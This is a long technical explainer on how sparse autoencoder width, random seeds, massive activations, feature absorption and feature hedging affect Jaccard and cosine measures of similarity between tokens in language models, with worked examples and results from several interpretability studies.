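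An overlap score can miss real similarity when an SAE combines attributes into single features. With six features, one for each color and each shape, a blue square and a blue circle share one of three active features, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33, while a blue square and a red circle score 0. With nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, both pairs score 0. The two SAEs can produce identical reconstructions, so reconstruction error can't be used to detect the problem.

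Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to break its features into parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A token about Einstein and a token about another German scientist could therefore activate different features made largely of the same parts.

They conclude that just making SAEs wider is unlikely to produce one correct list of features, and recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task. A researcher studying overlap should choose the width using one set of token pairs and report results on another. Otherwise, the researcher will tend to mistake a dictionary that happens to support the hypothesis for the right one.

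### What happens to one pair of tokens

If two tokens each have 20 active features and share 10 of them, they have 30 distinct active features between them, so their Jaccard overlap is 10 / 30 = 0.33. In a wider SAE, five of the shared features might split. If the two tokens activate different children of all five, they share only five features, and the overlap falls to 5 / 35 = 0.14. If they activate the same child each time, it stays at 0.33. In both cases, the tokens' raw activations and cosine similarity are unchanged.

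More generally, if each token has k active features, the pair shares s of them, and the tokens fall on different children of t shared features, then

Jaccard = (s − t) / (2k − s + t)

Each separation removes one shared feature from the top of the fraction and adds one distinct feature to the bottom.

Real dictionaries can grow much larger without activating many more features per token. Bussmann and Leask trained eight GPT-2 SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44. When a similar number of features activate from a dictionary up to 128 times as large, related tokens have more opportunities to activate different ones. Karne's overlap scores for Serbian in two scripts fell when the width rose from 16K to 262K.

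Splitting lowers the scores of unrelated tokens too, since a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens adds p² to the number they share on average. If it splits into c equally common children that never fire together, they add

c × (p / c)² = p² / c

A feature that fires on 10% of tokens adds 0.01 to the expected number of features that two random tokens share, while five children that fire on 2% each add only 0.002 in total. A score of 0.14 may therefore be more unusual in a wide dictionary than in a narrow one, so each width needs its own baseline. If the average for random pairs fell from 0.13 to 0.02 in the example, the adjusted score would fall from 0.23 to 0.13, and the lower baseline would explain only part of the loss.

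Whether the remaining loss of overlap is a fault depends on how the new features differ. If a feature for "bank" splits into one for money and one for rivers, a lower score between a financial use and a river use is an improvement, because it captures a difference in meaning that the narrow dictionary missed. But if a feature for money splits in a way that makes no difference to the model's later computation, the lower score comes from the dictionary and isn't evidence of how the model treats the tokens.

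One test of whether a split is real is whether the resulting features affect the model's predictions differently. The base64 features for letters and digits narrowly pass. They favoured largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer would have joined two consecutive digits into one token. The split is therefore real, but an overlap count gives it too much weight by treating two mostly similar features as completely different.

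### Concepts that come in degrees

Concepts such as date and temperature have no natural place to split. A few features can represent such a concept if they all fire at every value and vary in strength, or many features can each fire over a limited range of values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, calls the first arrangement capture and the second tiling. A concept manifold is the curved surface that the concept's values trace out among the activation vectors.

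Either arrangement can make an overlap count misleading. Under perfect capture, the same features represent every year from 1900 to 1999, so distinguishing 1901 from 1999 requires a weighted score rather than a plain Jaccard score.

Tiling can have the opposite problem. Suppose each feature covers w years and the ranges are spread evenly, with many features overlapping at every point. Two years that are d apart then share the features whose ranges include both. For d smaller than w, the overlap is

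Jaccard = (w − d) / (w + d)

and for larger gaps it is 0. If each feature covers 10 years, two dates five years apart score 0.33. If a wider dictionary has features that cover only four years each, the same dates score 0, as do dates 50 years apart. The overlap therefore measures distance in units set by the dictionary. If the ranges don't overlap at all, even neighbouring years on either side of a boundary share nothing.

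Bhalla and colleagues looked for these arrangements in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE at two widths, with target L0 values of 64, 128 and 256, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To test for capture, they added the best features for each concept one at a time and checked how many were needed to reconstruct the concept's curve. The reconstruction kept improving as they added many more features than the curve has dimensions, so no SAE represented the concept with a small, fixed group of features.

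Most SAEs were in an intermediate state that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, in which many partly redundant features fire and the active sets for different values of a concept overlap substantially. Neighbouring values therefore usually share some features, and sharing none is the extreme case. Still, in plots for days of the week, different features responded most strongly to different days.

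The features for years could also rank years oddly by similarity. In most of the SAEs, some features responded to a year's last digit and others carried information about the decade. If each year activated one feature of each kind and no others, 1984 and 1994 would share the feature for the digit 4, while 1989 and 1990 would share no features. The overlap would then be a poor measure of the time between years, though it may sensibly describe how they are written.

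### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's features can change even when its width and training data stay the same. EleutherAI trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the same data in the same order, but from different random starting weights. It paired their features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partner's. Only 53% were shared. Even with a third SAE to compare against, 35% of the first SAE's features had no match in either of the others. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable, so a feature can have a sensible label and still not recur in another training run.

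Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging figure in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They also paired features one to one, but averaged the cosines of the decoder directions instead of counting those above a threshold. The average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The two results are compatible, because an average of 0.80 can include many features below 0.7.

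Song and colleagues also found that common features recur more reliably across runs. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. This favors plain overlap counts, which depend heavily on common features, over rarity weights, which give the most influence to the features least likely to recur. In a synthetic test with 80 known features and a dictionary of 160, each SAE matched the known features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Extra width can make runs differ in this way because several learned features can be good matches for the same known feature, and each run learned different ones.

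Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature, they counted how many other runs contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

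Unstable features make up a smaller share of a token's active features than of the dictionary, because they fire less often. Gerasimov and colleagues report that an unstable feature fires on 0.18% of tokens on average, and a stable one on 0.44%. Multiplying these rates by the number of features in each group gives about 3 unstable features and 38 stable ones among the 64 active on an average token. The other 23 or so recur in some runs but not others. An overlap score should therefore vary less between runs than the dictionary-wide figures suggest.

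The type of SAE also affects this, though the studies disagree about how. In the GPT-2 experiments, ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at a similar L0. Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant to be the most consistent of seven types. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly between runs, and an average over the whole dictionary counts those features as much as the common ones.

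### A dominant direction rebuilt from different features

Some features that strongly affect the model's predictions are among the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, traces this to the dominant direction that massive activations can create. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, usually with five random seeds for each. Each token could have up to 64 active features, and the dictionary had four times as many features as the activation vector had coordinates.

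Delisle and Tan then set one feature at a time to zero and ranked the features by how much this damaged the model's predictions. In the five models with the clearest effect, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. The pattern was reversed in the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, and 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

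This happens because a single direction can be rebuilt in many ways. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the dominant direction v. One feature pointing along v can supply it with a value of 10. Two features at 45 degrees to v, on opposite sides of it, can also supply it with values of about 7.1 each, because their components along v add up to 10 and their sideways components cancel. The pair can tilt toward any perpendicular direction and its opposite, so different runs can learn different pairs. In the real SAEs, 38 to 106 features per model jointly represented the dominant direction in this way, about 1% of those that ever fired. At most 2.6% of these features recurred between runs.

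TopK limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so it doesn't favour the simpler solution. A penalty on the sum of the values does, because the pair's values total 14.1 and the single feature's value is 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

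How much this affects token overlap depends on the tokens. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features aligned at least slightly with the dominant direction. The features two such tokens share would mostly reflect how one training run reconstructed that direction. In Llama 3.1, the features responsible fire almost only on the first token, so comparisons between later tokens should be largely unaffected.

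### Does the ranking of pairs recur?

The same pairs of tokens could come out as most similar in every run even if the features were different each time. For example, two first tokens with massive activations could share nearly all their features in each run, whatever those features were. A reproducible similarity score therefore doesn't show that the explanation for it is reproducible.

The ranking can also change when two dictionaries' features cover the same space. Suppose three tokens lie in a plane at angles of 10°, 40° and 80°, and each token activates only the nearest feature. In an SAE with features at 30° and 90°, the first two tokens share a feature. In an SAE with features at 0° and 60°, the second and third tokens share one instead, so they become the most similar pair even though the angles between the tokens are the same.

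Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features in GPT-2 rarely recurred across runs, but the directions they covered as a group did. Different runs therefore seem to divide the same region in different ways. Within such a region, decoder-aware similarity should vary less between runs than a count of shared features.

Their other results suggest that most of the ranking would stay the same in another run. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so scores that weight features by strength should depend mainly on features that recur. A rough calculation for plain Jaccard also supports this. If two tokens have 64 features each and share 20, their overlap is 20 / 108 = 0.19. If three of the shared features are unstable and the tokens no longer share any of the three in another run, the overlap falls to 17 / 111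 = 0.15. That could reorder pairs with similar scores, but it wouldn't make a very similar pair look unrelated. Features that recur in only some runs would add further variation.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns features rather than pairs of tokens. A direct test would compute the overlap for the same few thousand pairs in each of several runs and correlate the rankings. Pairs in which both tokens are the same word should be tested separately, because a high correlation over all pairs could arise merely because identical tokens, such as two commas, have high overlap in every run.

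### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to compute the overlap at several widths and with several seeds, each with its own baseline. If a pair of tokens scores well above comparable pairs in every dictionary, its score doesn't depend on one way of splitting features. If the score falls as the dictionary widens, the researcher can look up which shared features disappeared and what replaced them. These comparisons show which conclusions depend on the choice of dictionary, though they don't identify the right width.

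Variance explained is a poor guide to choosing between dictionaries when one direction accounts for most of the variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the differences between ordinary tokens lie.

Another approach is to build several widths into one SAE. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries. The first group of features must reconstruct the activation vector on its own, then the first and second groups together, and so on. This should keep the early features general while later ones add detail. In the example with 20 active features per token, suppose the five shared features that split stay active alongside their children. Tokens that activate different children then score 10 / 40 = 0.25 instead of 0.14, and tokens that activate the same children score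 15 / 35 = 0.43, so the score reflects both the broad similarity and the finer difference.

That only works if the general feature stays active. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) make this one of their requirements for a good hierarchy, so "tennis" should fire whenever "tennis racket" does. In SAEs trained on images, they found that feature absorption systematically undermined the hierarchies. Sometimes a general feature failed to fire, and sometimes it fired more weakly as the specific one grew stronger, which would distort weighted overlap as well. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the types that Bhalla and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1, none of which captured continuous concepts compactly. Song and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs less consistent between runs than TopK SAEs.

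A researcher can instead merge sibling features after training and count shared groups. Merging the five split features in the example would return the overlap to 0.33. Deciding which features are siblings is harder. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping by the cosine between decoder directions failed to recover the three groups. Measures of how features fire together worked best. One of these also counts a strong tendency not to fire together, which can happen when each feature covers its own range of values. The test was small, and they describe this kind of grouping as a workaround.

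Merging can also combine unrelated features. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, and "blue square" points halfway between "blue" and "square". Its cosine with each is 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7 that the stitching studies used for GPT-2. Linking every pair above that threshold would connect "blue square" to "blue", "blue" to "blue circle", "blue circle" to "circle", and eventually every colour to every shape. All the features would then be in one group, so a blue square and a red circle would have an overlap of 1.

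To reduce differences between seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Overlap scores from such a dictionary should depend less on any one run, but the method favours common features and may leave out rare ones that matter for a particular pair of tokens.

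Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction from the activation vectors, trained the SAE on what remained and added the direction back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction also fell by up to 34%, because the SAE no longer used features to rebuild that direction. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features recurred, so ordinary seed dependence remained.

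For an existing SAE, they suggest ignoring the features aligned with the dominant direction, which make up 0.7% to 3.9% of those that fire. A researcher could drop these features from every active set before computing the overlap. That should be a small change for most tokens. But for tokens with massive activations in a model such as GPT-2, it would leave about one of 64 active features, too few for a useful comparison, so those tokens need a retrained SAE or should be left out.

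## How does feature absorption hide what two tokens share?

A feature labeled "begins with S" can fail to activate on a word that begins with S because a more specific feature carries the concept's direction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this failure "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. Because of it, two tokens can share a concept that the SAE has a feature for, even though that feature isn't among the ones they share.

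### Why training leads to absorption

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small artificial example. Each input was a sum of up to four mutually perpendicular concept directions of length one in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features learned one feature for each concept.

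They then let the second concept occur only together with the first, keeping the second's rate at 5%. This made the first concept a parent and the second its child, just as "begins with S" is a parent of the word "short". The parent's feature kept the right decoder direction but fired only when the child was absent. The child's feature fired at the right times, but its decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. The other two features stayed correct.

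A short calculation explains this. Let P be the parent's direction and Q the child's, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | P − δQ | P |
| Child | Q | Q + δP |

When only the parent is present, its feature has a value of 1 and the child's has a value of 0, which reconstructs P exactly. When both are present, the parent's feature has a value of 1 − δ and the child's has a value of 1. The reconstruction is

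(1 − δ)P + (Q + δP) = P + Q

This is exact for every δ, so the reconstruction error is always zero and only the sparsity penalty differs. The feature values add up to 1 when the parent is alone and to 2 − δ when both are present. In the example, 20% of inputs contain the parent alone and 5% contain both, so the average sum is

0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ)

It falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

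In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one, which most SAEs don't allow. If its length stays at one, the child's value has to rise to √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The average sum still falls steadily as δ increases, but only to 0.27, so absorption lowers it by less than the proof implies.

Training other kinds of SAE also rewards absorption. If the penalty counts active features, full absorption lowers the count by one whenever the child is present. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another feature, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a 12-concept example with an SAE that applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs.

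Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied across inputs, its feature sometimes fired weakly. With both concepts at strength 1, the parent's feature had a value of 0.22 and the child's 1.27. With the parent at strength 0.75, its feature didn't fire. The child's feature adds parent and child in a fixed proportion, so the SAE uses the parent's feature to make up any shortfall in the parent. Absorption can also happen without a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's feature still weakened from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

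### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept they could check on every token, so they chose the token's first letter. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give, and took the activation vector at the new word. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 20%. Most of the experiments used the smallest Gemma 2 model and Google's SAEs for it, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

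For each letter, they chose the feature whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter features tended to have high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, the letter features fired on more of the right words but also on more wrong ones.

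In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, feature 6510 is the main feature for "begins with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. In one test prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", where feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Feature 1085's cosine with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "begins with S" direction.

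Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that component. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed its component along the probe's direction, zeroing what remained of the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore got the first letter of "short" from a feature that looks as if it concerns only one word.

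The activation vectors for "short" and "snake" can both contain the S direction, but if feature 6510 fires only on "snake", comparing their active features would miss this similarity.

### How often it happens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first found the main features for each letter. They allowed several per letter, such as separate features for capital and lowercase L, because a concept split this way is still easy to find. They then collected the words for which the probe gave the right letter but none of the main features fired, and estimated the effect of removing each active feature. They counted a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got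 right.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 models. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The rates showed no obvious pattern by layer, and the letters affected varied widely between SAEs.

These rates are probably too low, because the method ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent's direction. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of this model, because by then attention has moved the letter to the position where the model answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, instead measures how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes. This measure works in every layer but doesn't show that the model uses the contribution.

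Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the first-letter analysis on 36 SAEs and 168,964 tokens. In one TopK SAE, the S feature failed to fire on 682 tokens that begin with S, and a feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. Usually the misses were spread across more features. Most absorbing features were for words or stems, and each accounted for only about 1% of the misses, though together they accounted for 50% to 71%.

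Results from the same study cast doubt on the idea that absorption is a child feature taking over its parent's direction. Almost all of the absorbing features also fired on tokens outside their parent's set, and half of the tokens they fired on didn't begin with the parent's letter. The "st" feature, for instance, also fired on "estanding". In TopK SAEs, the parent usually still had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features scored higher. In the artificial example, by contrast, the encoder reduced the parent's score to zero. Absorption in real SAEs may therefore have more than one mechanism.

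A feature can also miss tokens for reasons unrelated to absorption. Across these SAEs, the correlation between a letter feature's overall miss rate and its absorption rate was only 0.15. Counting only the misses where another feature fired in its place raised the correlation to 0.95.

### Evidence beyond first letters

First letters are easy to check, but most comparisons of tokens concern meaning. Grandien and colleagues found absorption in SAEs for images and tested whether it depends on the underlying model. They compared six kinds of SAE on representations from three image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4. The results were similar for all three, which suggests that how SAEs are trained matters more than the model they are trained on.

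There is less evidence about meaning in language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that weekdays have their own features, but 60% of these don't nest inside the feature for time. Absorption would produce this pattern, but other causes could too, so the 60% isn't a measured absorption rate.

### The effect on an overlap score

Suppose token A has the concepts P, a₁ and a₂, and token B has P, b₁ and b₂. The five concepts have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1. If each concept has its own feature, the tokens share one of five active features, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.2. The activation vectors have a dot product of 1 and each has length √3, so their cosine similarity is 0.33.

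If the feature for a₁ absorbs P, its decoder direction becomes (a₁ + P) / √2, and its value on token A becomes √2. Token A then has two active features, token B still has three, and they share none, so the Jaccard overlap is 0. The raw cosine is still 0.33 because the activation vectors haven't changed. Decoder-aware similarity, which includes the dot products between different features' directions, is also still 0.33. The directions of token A's feature for a₁ and token B's feature for P have a dot product of 1 / √2, so the pair adds √2 × 1 × (1 / √2) = 1 to the numerator, as much as the shared feature did before.

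The table adds a case of partial absorption, in which the parent's feature still fires on token A with a value of 0.2.

| Absorption of P | Jaccard | Weighted Jaccard | Code cosine | Decoder-aware and raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Partial, in token A | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Full, in token A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Full, in both tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

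Partial absorption doesn't affect plain Jaccard, but it removes most of the similarity from the two scores that depend on feature strength. Weighting by strength makes overlap less sensitive to weak and unreliable features but more sensitive to partial absorption.

Decoder-aware similarity gives the right score but may not show why the tokens are similar. If only token A absorbs P, the largest term pairs the "short" feature with the "begins with S" feature, and a reader could guess the connection. If both tokens absorb P, the largest term pairs "short" with "snake", and neither label is about the first letter.

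Real tokens have more active features, so losing one matters less. Two tokens with 20 active features each, eight of them shared, have a Jaccard overlap of 8 / 32 = 0.25. If absorption hides one of the shared features on token A, the overlap falls only to 7 / 32 = 0.22, but if it hides five, the overlap falls to 3 / 32 = 0.09. Several losses are plausible because different words mostly share general concepts, such as a topic or a part of speech, and these are the concepts that absorption hides.

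Absorption reduces overlap less between two uses of the same word than between different words. If token C has P, a₁ and c₂, it shares two concepts with token A, and their Jaccard overlap without absorption is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the feature for a₁ absorbs P in both tokens, they still share that feature, and the overlap falls to 1 / 3 = 0.33. The overlap between A and B falls from 0.2 to 0. Absorption can therefore make an SAE seem to represent particular words rather than what different words have in common.

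### A missing feature is weak evidence of difference

A shared feature is stronger evidence for a shared concept than the lack of a shared feature is against one. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of the tokens that have its concept and on 1% of those that lack it. Token A has the concept, and we want to know whether token B does too. If B has it, both tokens activate the feature with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, assuming that misses on the two tokens are independent. If B lacks it, the probability is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Seeing the feature in both tokens therefore multiplies the odds that B has the concept by 80. If at least one token doesn't activate it, the odds are divided by only 0.992 / 0.36, or about 2.8.

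This difference depends on precision. If the feature fires on 20% of the tokens that lack the concept, sharing it multiplies the odds by only 4. A label can also make a feature seem more precise than it is. In the SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, the features for letters often fired when the letter was near the start of a token, not only when it came first. The feature for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so two tokens that share it may not begin with the same letter.

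Averaging over many pairs doesn't correct for absorption. If a feature has 80% recall, about 64% of pairs that share its concept will share the feature, and a larger sample only estimates that 64% more precisely. A feature for "short" is likely to fire on nearly every occurrence of the word, so the S feature will be missing nearly every time. Averaging over many occurrences would make "short" match other S words only if the misses were random.

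The errors may also depend on word frequency. A common word is more likely to have its own feature, which can absorb the word's general concepts. If that is right, a study could find that common words share fewer features with their neighbours than rare words do, even when the underlying concepts are equally similar. Using the same SAE for every pair wouldn't remove this bias.

### Feature hedging can create false overlap

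A different problem, feature hedging, can occur when a narrow SAE has too few features for every concept and mixes correlated concepts into one feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

In their simplest example, an SAE has one feature for a parent P and its child Q. The parent is present in 25% of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction, at an angle θ from P towards Q, with no bias. The average squared error is

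0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

A feature that represents only P has θ = 0 and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when tan 2θ = 0.5, or θ is about 13°. At that angle, the feature contains about a quarter as much of Q as of P, close to what the trained SAE learned. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child never appears without the parent, so adding the child to the feature doesn't make it fire more often.

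False overlap is possible when the two concepts, P and Q, are correlated but can also occur separately. Suppose token A has only P, token B has only Q, and the SAE's one feature mixes P and Q. If the encoder has no threshold, the feature fires on both tokens. Their raw cosine is 0, but their Jaccard overlap is 1. Their decoder-aware similarity is also 1, because both reconstructions point along the same feature direction. Decoder-aware similarity can recover similarity that absorption hides from the active sets, but it can't recover a difference that the SAE has lost in reconstruction.

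A strong sparsity penalty removed this kind of hedging in the artificial example when the correlation was weak enough. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one can include a negative amount of the other. That feature then fires more weakly when both are present, which would lower a weighted overlap score.

To measure hedging in language models, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 features to a trained SAE and continues training. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that a new feature now represents, the old feature's decoder direction should move away from that concept. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but it occurred at every width tested. In one case, a single added feature learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was for "rel", an attribute that such links use.

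Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for another way to lose detail, in which an SAE represents apple and pear only by a shared feature for fruit. That would make two different fruits look identical. In their model, each child consists of the parent's direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. If k children are present at once and each active feature costs λ, coding every child costs kλ, while coding only the parent costs λ + α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

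λ > α²k / (k − 1)

When only one child is present, the formula never favors the parent, whatever the penalty. A token usually names one fruit, so the formula gives little reason to expect this loss when comparing single tokens. The decoder directions of SAEs for Pythia-160M did follow the predicted ordering across families of related words, but the test didn't examine which features fired on real tokens.

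*Feature Hedging* finds that hedging affects a feature's encoder and decoder directions in the same way, while absorption makes them differ. If so, close alignment between the two directions doesn't rule out hedging, though *HiPACE* rules it out on that basis, citing a median cosine of 0.94.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to choose a narrower or less sparse SAE. A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. A less sparse SAE, meaning one with a higher L0, also has less absorption. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' SAEs, the probability that the parent feature fired when the child did rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as L0 increased. But at high L0 the features responded to several unrelated concepts, so the extra overlap was less informative.

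Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption more directly because their smaller inner dictionaries must reconstruct the activation vector on their own. If a general feature in an inner dictionary failed to fire, no specific feature there could replace it. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* tries to balance the two problems by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. It tested this on the smallest Gemma 2 model with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 features, and ten training runs for each setting.

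The best compromise was to give each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about a third the weight of the largest. These SAEs did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on tests of feature splitting and of how well a few features identify a concept, and still scored well on absorption. Heavier inner dictionaries did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance absorption and hedging for every concept.

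Grandien and colleagues' results on images are less encouraging for weighted overlap, because Matryoshka SAEs reduced full absorption but remained prone to partial absorption. H-SAE, which builds the hierarchy into the SAE, made general and specific features fire together consistently. But their strengths remained poorly correlated, and the supposedly specific features were no more specific than their parent features.

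Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions would rule out the exact solution in the artificial example, because the two rows for the parent, P − δQ and P, are equal only when δ is 0. It wouldn't prevent hedging, which occurs even when the directions are the same. It would also give the encoder less freedom to separate concepts whose directions overlap, so reconstruction may be less accurate.

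Merging the absorbing features with the general one in a trained SAE is risky. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing features had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so grouping features by decoder direction would miss them. Counting every "st" token as an S token would also be wrong for words such as "estanding".

A researcher studying a known concept can train a probe and apply it to both tokens. This avoids the gaps in the feature, but it requires labelled examples and can't reveal a similarity that nobody thought to test. For TopK SAEs, checking the scores before the cut-off can also help, since the general feature may have scored just too low to be active.

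A researcher who has no particular concept in mind can look for token pairs whose decoder-aware similarity is much higher than their code cosine. Absorption may cause such a gap, but ordinary overlap between decoder directions can too. To help tell these cases apart, the researcher could remove the features behind the largest cross terms one at a time and check how the model's predictions change, as in the experiment on "short".

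## Which measure gives the right answer when the similarity is known in advance?

Absorption, hedging and feature splitting can each distort an overlap score, but the examples so far don't show how often they make overlap a worse measure than raw cosine. To find out, researchers need pairs of texts whose similarity they already know. They can get these from psychology studies in which people sorted words into categories and rated how well each word fit.

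### Human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the data from three 1970s studies. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and record how typical people consider each item to be of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues took vectors for the items from more than 40 models and asked whether the vectors group into the same categories. They also asked whether the items whose vectors are closest to that of the category's name are the ones people find most typical.

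Before SAEs, researchers ran this kind of test on word vectors. They converted dense vectors such as word2vec's into sparse ones and scored them against people's ratings of how similar two words are. Those methods gave each word the same vector in every sentence, so the scores don't carry over directly to tokens in context.

To compare the models' groups with the human categories, Shani and colleagues used adjusted mutual information (AMI):

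AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the information that the two groupings share, and E is the amount that random groupings with the same group sizes would share. H is the larger of the two groupings' entropies. I equals H only when the groupings are identical. If I is 2.5 bits, E is 0.5 and H is 4.5, the AMI is 0.5. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

The average AMI was about 0.45 for the models' stored word vectors, before any layer has processed them, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size mattered little for English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times as large.

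Bolik and colleagues repeated this test with the Jaccard overlap of active features as well as cosine. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and took the activation vectors at the word's tokens. They used eight models, five of them from the Gemma 3 family, and 35 sets of SAEs that differ in width, sparsity or training method. The k-medoids algorithm then chose one word as the centre of each group and assigned every other word to its nearest centre. The algorithm needs only the distance between each pair of words, taken as 1 minus their similarity, so it works the same way for both measures.

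Each measure's score is its highest AMI across layers. Overlap beat cosine with only 4 of the 35 sets of SAEs. In the Gemma models, though, the result depends heavily on how many features are active. The table gives the overlap scores for widths of 16K and 262K, in that order.

| Model | Raw cosine | Overlap, L0 of 60 to 150 | Overlap, L0 of 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.421, 0.463 | 0.398, 0.419 |
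| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.456, 0.470 | 0.415, 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466, 0.432 | 0.367, 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461, 0.409 | 0.376, 0.357 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.439, 0.444 | 0.385, 0.359 |
| Average | 0.447 | 0.449, 0.444 | 0.388, 0.381 |

The table leaves out SAEs with an intermediate L0, which exist only for some layers and so had fewer chances to reach a high score.

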